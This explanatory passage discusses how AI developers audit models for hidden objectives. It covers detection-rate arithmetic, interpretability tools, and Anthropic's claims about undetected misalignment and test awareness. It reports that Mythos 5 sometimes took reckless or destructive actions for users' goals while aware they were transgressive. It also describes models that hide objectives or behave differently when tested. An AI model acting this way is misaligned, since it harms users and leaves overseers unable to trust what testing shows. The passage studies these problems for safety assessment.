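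The experiment shows that auditors with full access can find an objective that another team misses from behaviour alone. It doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. It is also weak evidence about how much a clean audit should lower a tester's suspicion. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent, which would produce that result about 5 per cent of the time. If a tester starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a model has a hidden objective, and audits never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that estimate to 6.5 per cent at a 37 per cent detection rate and to 0.6 per cent at a 95 per cent rate.

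Developers supplement behavioural tests with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which the actions alone would not have shown. Anthropic's figures for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 also come from interpretability tools, so they are only as reliable as those tools.

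Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how the company trained its current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind a finite test most easily misses, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.
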